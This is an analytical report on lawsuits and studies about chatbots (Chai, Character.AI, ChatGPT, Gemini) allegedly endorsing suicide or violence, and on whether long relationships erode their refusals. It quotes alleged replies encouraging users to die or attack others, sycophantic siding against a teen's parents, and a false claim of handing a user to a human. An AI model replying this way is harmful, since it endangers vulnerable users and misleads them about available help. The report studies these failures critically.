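Bad replies were probably common in new conversations, since two reporters were unlikely to have both seen one by chance. Suppose Chai's model had a working refusal that failed once in every 1,000 messages. A reporter who sent 70 messages, the daily limit for free users, would see a failure about 7% of the time, and two reporters would both see one only about 0.5% of the time. The real odds were somewhat higher, because the reporters were looking for trouble and newsrooms rarely publish tests in which nothing goes wrong. The plan was also not veiled, since De Standaard's journalist asked in plain words whether he should kill himself.

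This points much more to an absent refusal than to erosion. Shirley's early attempts to cheer the user up show that the model could write a kind reply, as expected of a model trained on novels, in which characters sometimes comfort each other. But it told the user to go ahead a few messages later, so it could not be relied on to refuse. Too few lines have been published to tell whether this was a small case of erosion within one sitting or the model was unreliable from the first message.

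The control is also weak because the reporters used different characters from Pierre's, possibly on a newer version of the model, and did not count how many replies were good or bad. Their tests show that Chai's system could produce an endorsement without a long relationship, but not whether a long relationship made one more likely. Chai's scoring model used only the last couple of hundred words, and De Ketelaere said that Eliza was lying when it claimed to remember an earlier discussion with Pierre. If she was right, most of the six weeks of conversation was not in the model's input and could have affected its replies only through what Pierre wrote next.

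Tests of other companion apps also found bad replies without a long history. According to De Standaard, a Replika chatbot in 2021 told an Italian journalist to kill someone, and another journalist got one to advise suicide. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection* describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps and classed over half of the replies as unhelpful or risky. Tests between May and July 2026 still found problems. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) had a language model play people in suicidal crisis in new 20-turn conversations. A second model, acting as judge, flagged an average of 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation on Character.AI and Replika, against 5.0 for general assistants. The flags covered other failings besides endorsement, such as playing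 down the risk, and the study didn't include Chai.

### Chai's warning message

Shortly before La Libre's story appeared, De Standaard sent Rialan a screenshot of a Chai chatbot urging suicide. He replied that the bots "are meant to be friends", that the company had never meant to harm anyone and that its team was very small. A few days later he sent a screenshot of a new warning that he said users now saw when suicide came up: "If you have suicidal thoughts, do not hesitate to seek help" (The Markup's translation). William Beauchamp, another founder, told Vice that the team had "worked around the clock" on the feature once it heard of the death.

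Beauchamp described the warning as a helpful text that the app places underneath the chatbot's message, as Twitter and Instagram do under posts. In the example he sent to Vice, a user asks a character named Emiko what it thinks of suicide, and the answer includes a hotline and the remark "It's pretty bad if you ask me." Text placed underneath a reply does not change the reply, so a user could receive a hotline number and an endorsement together. If the warning depended on an explicit mention of suicide, it might not have appeared when Pierre offered to sacrifice himself for the planet.

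Vice tested the app again with the feature in place, and the chatbot still gave the reporter help with dying by suicide when explicitly asked. Chai continued to judge its chatbots by how long they kept people interested. For example, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a paper on combining three smaller models into one chatbot, reports that the combined chatbot beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on user engagement.

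## What does the record show in the Setzer case against Character.AI?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024, after talking to characters on Character.AI for more than ten months. His favourite, which he called Dany, imitated Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from *Game of Thrones*. Dany told Setzer at least once not to hurt himself, whereas Eliza reportedly never contradicted Pierre. In their last published exchange, Dany urged Setzer to "come home", and neither mentioned death.

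Most of the public evidence comes from Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Many of the messages that newspapers have since quoted are ones she selected for her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024). She had reset a password to get into his account and recovered only some of his conversations, according to *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025), an article on the website of Tech Justice Law Project, which represents her.

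Even the recovered text may not be what the model wrote. Users could edit a character's reply, and the word "edited" appears under some messages in Setzer's account. Garcia believes the messages in her complaint's screenshots are unedited unless they carry that label.

### Ten months with Dany

Setzer began using the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He wrote mostly as invented members of the Targaryen family, under names such as Aegon, Jaeden and Daenero. The Dispatch's *AI Chatbots and Product Liability, Explained* (2025) reprints an exchange in which the chatbot Dany tells its "little brother" that it was worried when it didn't see him all morning, and he explains that he was in the training yard. Other conversations were romantic or sexual, and he also talked to at least two characters that posed as therapists or counsellors.

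By May or June 2023, Setzer had become withdrawn and left his school's junior varsity basketball team. He was having serious trouble at school by August, and late in the year he started paying $9.99 a month for the premium version of the app. In November and December he saw a therapist five times. The therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder but didn't know about Character.AI. Garcia alleges that the app caused her son's decline. The timing is consistent with that, but also with him becoming depressed for other reasons and spending more time with Dany as a result.

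On 23 February 2024, after Setzer talked back to a teacher, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. That day he wrote in his journal that he would do anything to be with Dany again. He tried to reach the app through his mother's Kindle and her work computer. Five days later he found the phone and logged on.

### Objections and alleged encouragement

The Christian Post prints Dany's clearest objection. Setzer, writing as Daenero, had said he wanted to be free from the world and from himself. Dany told him not to talk like that and added, "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me." Setzer replied that maybe they could "die together and be free together".

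The *Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, which ruled on whether the suit could proceed, includes a second exchange. Setzer tells Dany "I won't", apparently in answer to a plea not to hurt himself. He says he will keep living and trying to get back to Dany so they can be together, and asks it not to hurt itself either. Dany promises, then asks him to stay faithful and not to entertain other women's interest.

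Garcia's main example of encouragement comes from another conversation. She alleges that after Setzer expressed suicidal thoughts, Dany repeatedly returned to the subject and asked whether he had a plan. He said he was considering something but didn't know whether it would work or be painless. Dany answered, "That's not a reason not to go through with it."

| Date | What Setzer had written | The character's reply | Grade |
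|---|---|---|---|
| Not published | Wants to be free from the world and himself | "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me" | Discouraging |
| Not published | Will keep living and trying to get back to Dany | Promises not to hurt itself; asks him to be faithful | No plan to respond to |
| Some time in 2023 | Repeatedly says that he wants to take his life | Turns the conversation to sex, as Garcia describes it | Failing to object |
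| Not published | Is considering something but has doubts about it | "That's not a reason not to go through with it" | Approving, if read literally |
| 28 February 2024 | Could "come home right now" | "... please do my sweet king" | Approving, if "home" meant death |

Taken literally, the fourth reply means that his doubts shouldn't stop him, which is an endorsement. But it is an awkward double negative, and language models sometimes garble negation. "That's not a reason to go through with it" would have been an objection, so the meaning depends heavily on the surrounding messages. Asking about a plan is also ambiguous, since a crisis counsellor would ask the same question to get the person help. But Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the chatbot never urged her son to talk to a human who could help.

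Dany's objection also had a weakness, which was that it stayed within the romance. The reason it gave Setzer to live was that Dany could not bear to lose him, and he could accept that reason and still imagine dying with Dany. Sarai's objections on Christmas Eve to Chail dying left room for much the same hope.

### What "come home" could mean

Setzer was the first to use the phrase "come home" in the published part of the last exchange. He promised that he would, and Dany asked him to do so "as soon as possible". He then asked, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" Dany replied that he should, and Setzer died moments later.

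"Home" now seems to mean death because we know how the evening ended, but the model had only the text in its context. In a story where Dany worries when its brother is away for a morning, asking him to come home is an ordinary line. The phrase could also have meant returning to the app, because he had just recovered his phone after five days without it. His earlier promise had also connected getting back to Dany with staying alive.

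Setzer's earlier messages should have made "home" more alarming. He had told Dany that he wanted to be free from himself and had suggested that they die together. Someone who remembered those messages might have stopped the role-play and asked what he meant. It isn't publicly known whether they were still in the model's context that night.

The last exchange may therefore be a missed refusal. Dany objected when Setzer spoke of hurting himself and approved when he spoke of coming home, so the change in wording could explain the change in response without any effect of accumulated affection. The model may even have had too little history to work from. Given only recent messages, a model would probably interpret "home" as romantic, but given his earlier talk of suicide as well, it might connect the two. Clearing the memory would therefore make this kind of failure more likely.

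Unpublished messages could show that this reading is wrong. Garcia told the subcommittee that her son made other statements in the minutes before his death. Her lawyers have read them, but she has not been allowed to because Character.AI claims they are trade secrets. If he stated his intention plainly in one of them, Dany's "please do" was not a response to veiled language.

Some summaries make the language seem more explicit than it was. Fortune (2025) reports that the suit alleges Setzer expressed suicidal thoughts moments before his death and that the bot told him to come home. The published lines from that evening contain no statement of suicidal thoughts, and The Christian Post places his talk of being free from himself in a different session.

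### Tests on new accounts

Garcia's side ran its own tests of the app. In June 2024, a tester opened an account as a 13-year-old and talked to a character about joining it in its world. The character said that "something bad" might happen and that the idea was too dangerous. But when the tester wrote "I don't want to be here anymore", the character said yes and told the tester to come to its reality.

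The tester had no ten-month relationship with the character, yet the model still approved a veiled statement of this kind, as we would expect from a missed refusal. The character hesitated and treated the journey as dangerous, but then agreed to it. It may have recognised danger only as part of the plot.

After Setzer's death, his aunt also tried the app. Garcia alleges that the aunt had the same experience as her nephew in 2023, when a character ignored his repeated statements that he wanted to die and turned the conversation to sex. If plain statements failed in a new conversation too, the model may not have reliably refused at all, which would be a better explanation than veiled wording that got past a refusal. Dany's objections don't rule this out, just as Shirley's kind replies didn't on Chai.

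There is also some evidence that the model declined some requests. In the 2024 tests, one character hesitated to tell a self-described 13-year-old how to get a fake ID, but readily answered a question about obtaining drugs. The model seems to have refused inconsistently, but this evidence doesn't show how it handled suicide.

The plaintiff's side ran all these tests, possibly on a newer model than the one Setzer used. The complaint doesn't report how often each result occurred, and a single screenshot can't establish that because responses can vary between chats. In one of the complaint's own examples, the testers created a character called Clean Talker and instructed it never to curse. It listed curse words as soon as a user asked, but in a new chat it was reluctant at first and then gave only some.

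### What would show erosion

Someone would need Character.AI's full, dated log to show that the relationship weakened Dany's refusals. The log would have to show Dany rejecting plain suicidal statements early on and approving equally plain ones later. The published messages don't form such a sequence. The ignored statements from 2023 were a failure that came before the one in February 2024, and nobody can tell whether Dany's clearest objection came before or after either of them.

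The chance of at least one bad reply about suicide also depends on how many times Setzer raised the subject, rather than on his total number of messages. Suppose he raised it 20 times and the model always had a one-in-ten chance of responding badly. The chance of at least one bad reply would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, even though the model's safeguards had not eroded. With a constant failure rate of one in a hundred, it would be about 18%. (Both rates are invented.) A few bad replies over ten months are therefore weak evidence of erosion unless we also know how often the model responded well.

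A comparison across the ten months might also mix different versions of the model. Garcia's complaint cites reports that Character.AI trained its own language model and fed conversations from the app back into training. The comparison would need the original text of any edited replies, since the app may have put the edited version back into the context as though Dany had written it.

### Safeguards in 2023 and early 2024

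Character.AI does not appear to have published an account of how it trained its model to respond to suicidal users in those years. The court documents contain only fragments of this information, nearly all from the plaintiff. The most informative is co-founder Noam Shazeer's remark to the Washington Post in October 2022 that he loved "presenting language models in a very raw form". It suggests light safety training at launch, but the company may have added more before Setzer joined six months later.

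The app displayed a reminder that "everything Characters say is made up!" Garcia argues that the type was too small and that the characters contradicted it by insisting they were real people. She also alleges that her son lacked the maturity to understand that Dany was not real. Fast Company's *Character.ai lawsuit sets up legal fight over companion chatbots*, by contrast, reads her complaint as describing a boy who knew this, though a user who knows that a character is fictional can still want to join it.

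A filter blocked at least some replies by the summer of 2024. In a test lasting just under an hour that August, a message appeared eight times saying the chatbot had produced inappropriate content. The blocked replies were sexual, but much sexual material still got through. Garcia believes Character.AI changed its settings around July 2024, about when it raised the app's age rating from 12+ to 17+, so the August test doesn't establish which filters were running in February.

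Garcia testified that the platform had no mechanism to protect her son or alert an adult. The company told Fortune in March 2025 that its staff moderated characters proactively and in response to user reports, using blocklists to help. That statement, made a year after Setzer's death, describes moderation of the characters themselves. A list of forbidden words would not have blocked the phrase "come home" in any case.

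### The course of the lawsuit

Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in federal court in Orlando on 22 October 2024. She claimed that the app was a defective product, that its makers had been negligent and had failed to warn users, and that they were liable for her son's death. Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its users' right to receive the chatbots' output and that product liability law did not apply because the app was a service.

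In a ruling filed on 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. At this stage, an American court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway accepted that Character.AI could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which under Florida law typically requires physical contact and conduct directed at the plaintiff or witnessed by her. She allowed the claims against Google to continue.

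Conway allowed Garcia to bring product liability claims over defects in the app's design, such as the lack of age checks, but not over ideas its characters expressed in the conversations. A trial on those claims might therefore never have settled what "come home" meant, although it would still have had to examine whether the defects caused Setzer's death. Conway wrote that Setzer "may have been ultimately harmed" by his interactions with the characters, but this is not a finding, because she had heard no evidence on that question.

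After the ruling, Character.AI said in a statement quoted by Cheddar that it cared deeply about users' safety and aimed to provide an "engaging and safe" space. In August 2025, Shazeer again asked to be dismissed from the case. He expressed sympathy for the family but denied that they could hold him personally liable, and said that safety concerns had played no part in his decision to leave Google and start the company.

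The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"*, a syndicated news report, confirms that both Character.AI and Google settled that month. No jury heard the case, and neither a court nor the settlement determined whether the chatbot caused or contributed to Setzer's death.

### The Texas and Kentucky suits

Two Texas families, represented by some of the same lawyers as Garcia, sued Character.AI on 9 December 2024. Popular Science's *AI chatbot suggested a teen kill his parents, lawsuit claims* describes one of the teenagers as a boy with high-functioning autism who started using the app at 15, around April 2023. When he complained to its characters about his parents' limits on his phone and social media, one replied that it was sometimes not surprised to read about children who kill their parents after years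 of abuse. It said such stories made it "understand a little bit why it happens" and that it had "no hope" for his parents.

The headline overstates the message, which doesn't tell him to kill anyone. The published screenshot also shows no plan of his, so the reply isn't strictly an endorsement. In one way it is worse than the approval Sarai gave Chail, because the character apparently brought up killing on its own, in response to a complaint about screen time. It also likened ordinary household rules to a decade of abuse. A second character, posing as a psychologist, wrote that his entire childhood seemed to have been stolen from him. Both replies took his side against his parents, which is typical of sycophancy.

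The lawyers allege that he became withdrawn and violent within six months and lost 20 pounds. His parents discovered the conversations in November 2023. At the Senate hearing where Garcia spoke, another mother gave up her anonymity to describe what appears to be the same case, giving an account of grooming and psychological abuse of her autistic son (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025). Neither her testimony nor the single screenshot shows how the characters responded to his complaints in the first weeks, so we can't tell whether they became more hostile to his parents over time.

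Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement announcement. The lawsuit was the first by a US state over chatbot harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The Kentucky Attorney General alleged that the app lacked effective age verification, parental controls and adequate filters. Character.AI had by then removed open-ended chats for under-18s, a change it had announced for November 2025, but the state disputed that the ban was complete. The company said it would "continue to defend our technology and our commitment to user safety" (WKMS, 2026).

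The state had blacked out many of its specific allegations, but it filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. NDTV's report on the filing includes examples that NDTV dates to 2025. One character insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended starvation. Another encouraged someone who was considering self-harm. In March 2025, a user emailed the company's help centre to report that a character had mocked them as mentally ill, wished them luck in getting help and told them to kill themselves.

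If the quotations are accurate, some of these replies are endorsements, and the encouragement of self-harm came in reply to a plainly stated intention. But according to the report, it's unclear whether all the messages came from ordinary users or some came from investigators testing the app, and whether anyone had designed the characters to be cruel. The filing alleges that at least some of the users were children but doesn't give everyone's age. Character.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and Google said it had no part in developing the company's products.

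The insults are very different from Dany's affection and can't be explained as flattery. A character written as a bully or a model with weak safety training might produce them in its first reply. The Kentucky quotations are evidence that Character.AI's system could still produce dangerous replies in 2025, but without the earlier messages in each chat, they aren't evidence that long relationships made such replies more likely.

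## Has it happened with assistants that were trained to refuse?

The families of Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin and Jonathan Gavalas allege that it has. Raine and Shamblin used ChatGPT, Gavalas used Gemini, Google's general assistant, and all three died by suicide in 2025. In each case, the family alleges that the assistant encouraged the user to die, though it reportedly also pointed him to help. As of December 2026, no court appears to have made a finding on the alleged encouragement in any of their lawsuits.

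These cases test erosion better than the earlier ones because these assistants had a tendency to refuse that could erode. Sarai and Eliza may never have had one, and Dany objected too few times to tell. An assistant that gives a suicidal user a hotline number can evidently respond to the danger, so it is less likely that it endorsed the user's plan because it never had that tendency. The order of the replies then matters most, because if the tendency eroded, the refusals would come first and the endorsement later.

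A hotline number is weaker evidence of a refusal than it seems, because it can appear beside an endorsement, as Chai's warning text could. The evidence is somewhat better for ChatGPT, because OpenAI describes its hotline referrals as "built into model behavior", which suggests that the model itself had learned to give them.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Raine was 16 when he died on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. According to their *Complaint* (2025), he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, about seven months before his death. His parents allege that the conversations grew friendlier, he started to open up about his life, and ChatGPT took on "the role of confidant and therapist" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

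Fortune (2025) reports that the parents allege ChatGPT kept up harmful conversation for months, helped their son write a suicide note and kept him from reaching out to family and friends. Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide* adds that ChatGPT allegedly gave him feedback on his preparations on the day he died. If the exchanges happened as alleged, ChatGPT did much more than fail to object, because helping with the note and giving the feedback both endorsed his plan and helped him with it.

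Law Commentary also quotes ChatGPT telling Raine that his brother had met only the version of him that Raine chose to show, while it had seen everything and was "Still your friend." The reply presents the chatbot as closer to Raine than a brother who might have helped him, though it doesn't endorse a plan.

In its November 2025 answer to the suit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death and said it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about what the log contains. But the total is of little use in judging erosion without the dates of those referrals. If they were frequent in the winter and had stopped by April, that would be strong evidence of erosion. If they continued at the same rate to the end, the model could still detect the danger, and its worst replies would need another explanation.

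The parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged their son's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. A program outside the model may therefore have detected the danger, whether or not the model's own refusals had failed. The parents argue that the company could have stopped the conversations, since it already blocked requests for copyrighted material.

The court may never need to decide why those refusals failed. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* makes seven claims, including defective design and failure to warn. A jury could accept either of those two without deciding whether the safeguards weakened over seven months or were unreliable from September.

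### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, in which it acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". This is the most direct evidence of safeguards eroding in any of these cases, because OpenAI can read its own logs and had good reason to play down the weakness.

OpenAI's admission is still general. It referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Raine, and it gave no figures for how long a conversation must be before the safeguards weaken or how much they weaken. Its example, in which the assistant refers a user to a hotline but gives a bad answer many messages later, is also consistent with exposure. Only its remark that the safety training itself may degrade describes erosion.

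The Decoder reports that in OpenAI's later measurements, the share of replies about suicide that met the company's standard rose from 77% to 91% with one update. If each reply independently has a 91% chance of meeting the standard, a user who raises the subject ten times has about a 61% chance (1 − 0.91¹⁰) of receiving at least one that falls short. At 77%, the chance is about 93%. But a substandard reply is not necessarily an endorsement, and the company's test conversations may have been harder than ordinary ones.

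The statement also attributes the weakness to the length of the conversation, but the families mostly blame affection and flattery. If length is the cause, three hundred messages about a tax return should weaken the safeguards too, while affection might weaken them even in a short exchange.

OpenAI described a second problem with nearly the opposite cause. When a user starts a new chat, the model may have no record that the user mentioned suicide in an earlier one. The company said it was researching ways to make the model respond appropriately in the new chat. OpenAI has since claimed over 95% reliability in longer conversations, according to The Decoder, and in May 2026 it announced updates to address risk that emerges over time.

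### Zane Shamblin's last conversation

Shamblin, a 23-year-old from Texas, died on 25 July 2025 after a conversation with ChatGPT that lasted more than four hours. His parents, Kirk and Alicia Shamblin, sued OpenAI in Los Angeles that November. *Seven lawsuits accuse ChatGPT of triggering suicidal thoughts and delusions* (The Express Tribune, 2025) covers their suit and six others against the company.

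CNN reviewed more than 70 pages of this log and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly reinforced the son's suicidal thoughts, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Encouraged Their Son's Suicide* (2025). One reply was "You're not rushing. You're just ready." This is clearly approval, because it treats his death as a well-made decision. CNN's review makes it likely that ChatGPT wrote these words, but it can't establish what effect they had.

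ChatGPT reportedly gave him a hotline number only after about four hours. If its safeguards had eroded over that evening, the referral should have come before the encouragement, but hours of encouragement came first. Veiled language doesn't explain the delay well either, because his parents allege that he was describing his plan as the conversation went on.

If the whole history is longer than that night's messages, ChatGPT might have discouraged him firmly in earlier months and stopped by July. The last conversation would then show only the end of that erosion. His parents' account suggests a more constant failure. According to *OpenAI Suicide Lawsuit*, a page by The Lanier Law Firm, one of the firms representing them, they claim that ChatGPT repeatedly failed to intervene meaningfully when he expressed suicidal thoughts, and that it encouraged him to withdraw from his family. Determining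 whether its responses worsened or were inadequate from the start would require comparing its first reply to a suicidal thought with its last.

According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), the parents also allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation over to a human when no human was there. A language model can write such a message simply because it is plausible in a crisis. Counting referrals can therefore mislead, since anyone counting safety messages in the log might record this one as a success. If Shamblin believed the message and waited, it would have been worse for him than silence.

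His parents blame the design of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Tech Justice Law, which also represents them, says it was built to track past conversations, mirror the user's emotions and respond with affection. On this account, a general assistant had become something close to an AI companion, although nobody had sold it as one. The organisation also says that the case is now part of a coordinated proceeding, in which one California judge manages similar suits together, and that the Shamblins are the first plaintiffs to accuse OpenAI and Altman of manslaughter. The accusation is part of a civil suit, not a criminal charge.

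### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

Gavalas, 36, lived in Jupiter, Florida. He started using Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, travel planning and help with writing, and he died on 2 October, according to Fortune (2026). His father, Joel Gavalas, found 2,000 pages of chat logs from about two months of use, The Decoder reports. Joel sued Google in a California federal court on 4 March 2026.

The father alleges that over those weeks Gemini began speaking to his son as a lover, that his son called it his wife, and that it sent him on missions to obtain a body for it. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* quotes the father describing the end as a "four-day descent into violent missions and coached suicide".

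Three days before his death, one of these missions took Gavalas to the area around Miami International Airport. Gemini allegedly guided him to stage a "catastrophic accident" there and destroy all records and witnesses, O'Brien (2026) reports for the Associated Press. According to Court Watch, a site that follows court filings, he then told Gemini that the truck he was expecting hadn't come, and Gemini replied that the Department of Homeland Security was watching him, that the mission was compromised and that he should abort. He drove home, and nobody was hurt.

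By this account, Gemini told him to abort the mission because the imaginary enemy had discovered it. That ended the danger for the day, but it wasn't a refusal, and he still had every reason to try again. Dany's objection to Setzer hurting himself had a similar limit, because it too made sense only inside the story. If the father is right, the airport episode also goes further than endorsement, because the plan came from the chatbot, whereas Sarai approved a plan that Chail already had.

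Gemini also allegedly denied that it and Gavalas were role-playing. The natural defence of its failure to refuse would be that it treated the missions as fiction. The denial counts against that defence, but not decisively, because a model playing a character in a thriller could also insist that the danger was real. If the denial happened, it shows that Gavalas couldn't rely on Gemini to tell him whether they were role-playing.

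The alleged last messages are harder to explain as a misunderstanding. According to CBS News, when Gavalas said plainly that he was afraid of dying, Gemini replied with a euphemism: "[Y]ou are not choosing to die. You are choosing to arrive." In Setzer's last exchange, by contrast, the boy himself had introduced the phrase "come home", and the model may not have connected it with death.

Google says Gemini told Gavalas many times that it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. A spokesperson said that Gemini "is designed not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm". The father's lawyers claim that Google designed it to "never break character". If Google is right about the reminders, that claim is too strong, since each reminder broke character. But Gemini must then have gone back to playing his wife after the reminders, perhaps many times.

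The Miami Herald reports a further allegation that Google's systems flagged the account for sensitive content 38 times in five weeks but never restricted it. "Sensitive content" may cover much besides suicide and violence, so the number of flags doesn't show that Google knew of either plan. Their dates might help show when the conversations became dangerous.

TIME reports that Gavalas's wife had asked for a divorce and that he faced a criminal case over an alleged assault on her, to which he had pleaded not guilty. These circumstances bear on why he died, but they can't explain what Gemini allegedly wrote.

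### The order of the replies

| | Raine, ChatGPT | Shamblin, ChatGPT | Gavalas, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of use | September 2024 to April 2025 | Until July 2025, ending in a conversation of over four hours | August to 2 October 2025 |
| Change of tone (alleged) | From schoolwork to "confidant and therapist" | From assistant to companion | From shopping and travel to a marriage |
| Referrals to help | More than 100, according to OpenAI | A hotline number about four hours into the last conversation | "Many times", according to Google |
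| Endorsement (alleged) | Help with a note; feedback on the last day | Throughout the last conversation | Mainly in the last four days |

Gavalas's case looks most like an erosion of refusals. He began with ordinary requests, Gemini's tone changed, and the worst replies came at the end. Raine's case follows a similar order, though the dates are less certain, and the known part of Shamblin's follows the opposite order. None of the three histories includes a series of comparable messages with a date and a reply for each. The families' lawyers chose most of the published excerpts to show harm, and the companies have responded with totals.

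The failures seem to have come in clusters, which is evidence against exposure as the only cause. If it were, the bad replies would be scattered among hundreds of sound ones. Instead, the four days of missions, surveillance and "arrival" formed one continuous story, as did the four hours of telling a man that he was ready. Because the model's own replies become part of its context, one bad reply could make another more likely, which would be erosion even if the first happened by chance.

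The users' messages would have clustered as well, because a man in crisis writes about death far more often in his last days than in his first weeks. That alone would lead to more bad replies. OpenAI and Google are best placed to separate these effects by running the last messages with and without the history, but neither appears to have published such a test for these conversations.

### The Florida State University suit

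A fourth case involves violence against others, and intimacy plays little part in the published allegations. A gunman killed Tiru Chabba at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, has sued OpenAI and the alleged gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in federal court in Florida (Agraz, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*). She alleges that Ikner used ChatGPT for months before the shooting and that it helped him plan and carry out the attack.

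OpenAI denies enabling violence, according to The Daily Record's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI over child safety risks* (2026). The dispute is over whether ChatGPT encouraged Ikner or only gave him already public information. That dispute doesn't arise over "You're just ready" because the phrase contains no information.

Whether the answers were endorsement depends on what Ikner had disclosed. If he never revealed a plan, factual replies may have been useful to him without approving of anything. The same replies would count as help if he had revealed one. It is also possible that no single question revealed the plan but months of questions together did, in which case the assistant should have refused but didn't.

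OpenAI says it sends conversations in which users plan to harm others to human reviewers, who can ban the account or refer an imminent threat to the police. It described this process four months after the shooting and didn't say when the process began. At that time, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting. In June he filed a civil suit that cites both Ikner and Raine, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

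### The states' lawsuits

Eight more states filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Some reports incorrectly describe a joint suit. The Nebraska Attorney General's *Archived News* lists that state's suit, which accuses OpenAI of deceiving Nebraskans about ChatGPT's safety, under the same date. The states rely on consumer protection law, so the central question is whether OpenAI misled the public. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established the allegations.

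Arizona's complaint comes closest to addressing whether a long relationship erodes an assistant's refusals. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* reports that the state's attorney general calls ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic" and alleges that its habit of agreeing overrides its safety guardrails. That could be true even if a long history with the user made no difference.

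Nine states, including Florida, have sued over similar harms, but their suits draw on much of the same evidence. Iowa's petition cites earlier suits by parents, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). When Texas announced its suit later in October, it blamed OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026), repeating words from Florida's June complaint. Unless the states obtain complete logs from OpenAI, their suits add legal pressure but little new evidence about how ChatGPT's replies changed over time.

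OpenAI responded to the eight suits by saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Some of the allegations may predate a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it introduced in August 2026, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. The eight suits were still pending in mid-November, when California filed its own suit. That suit concerns a cyberattack by OpenAI's models, not their conversations with vulnerable users, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

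## How common is such endorsement, and does it change what people do?

Nobody has measured how often chatbots endorse harmful plans among users in general. The rate can't be estimated from the lawsuits, because lawyers chose most of the published messages. Researchers have come closer by collecting whole chat histories from people who say a chatbot harmed them, and conversations that Replika users posted online. Both collections probably contain a higher share of bad replies than ordinary use does. The best experiments on whether an endorsement changes what a person then does are about quarrels, not plans to hurt anyone.

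### Nineteen chat histories

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Many came from a support group for such users, and some had already appeared in widely read news stories. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time of Raine's and Shamblin's deaths.

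These people were mostly using a general assistant, but many treated it as a companion. All 19 expressed affection for the chatbot, and in 15 cases the affection was romantic. One person began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

The researchers wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient". A language model then applied the codes to every message. To check the model, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, and its labels matched the human majority on 77.9% of them. The model missed few messages that deserved a code but wrongly flagged many that didn't. People confirmed only 183 of the 299 messages it flagged.

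Human reviewers checked every message the model flagged for two especially important codes. They kept 69 of the 81 messages flagged for users' suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for thoughts of violence against others. The researchers then tallied how the chatbot responded within the next three messages.

| Within three messages, the chatbot | After 69 messages with suicidal thoughts | After 82 messages with violent thoughts |
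|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feeling | 66.2% (47) | 59.6% (50) |
| Discouraged harm or, for suicide, pointed to help | 56.4% (40) | 16.7% (14) |
| Encouraged harm or helped with it | 9.9% (7) | 33.3% (28) |

The rows can overlap, since the chatbot might acknowledge a feeling and discourage the act in the same reply. The last row corresponds to endorsement. The most common outcome, in at least 40 of the 82 violent cases, was that the chatbot neither discouraged nor encouraged the user.

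In one example, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted revenge after that, "do it with her beside you". The chatbot encouraged him to delay the attack but still endorsed it.

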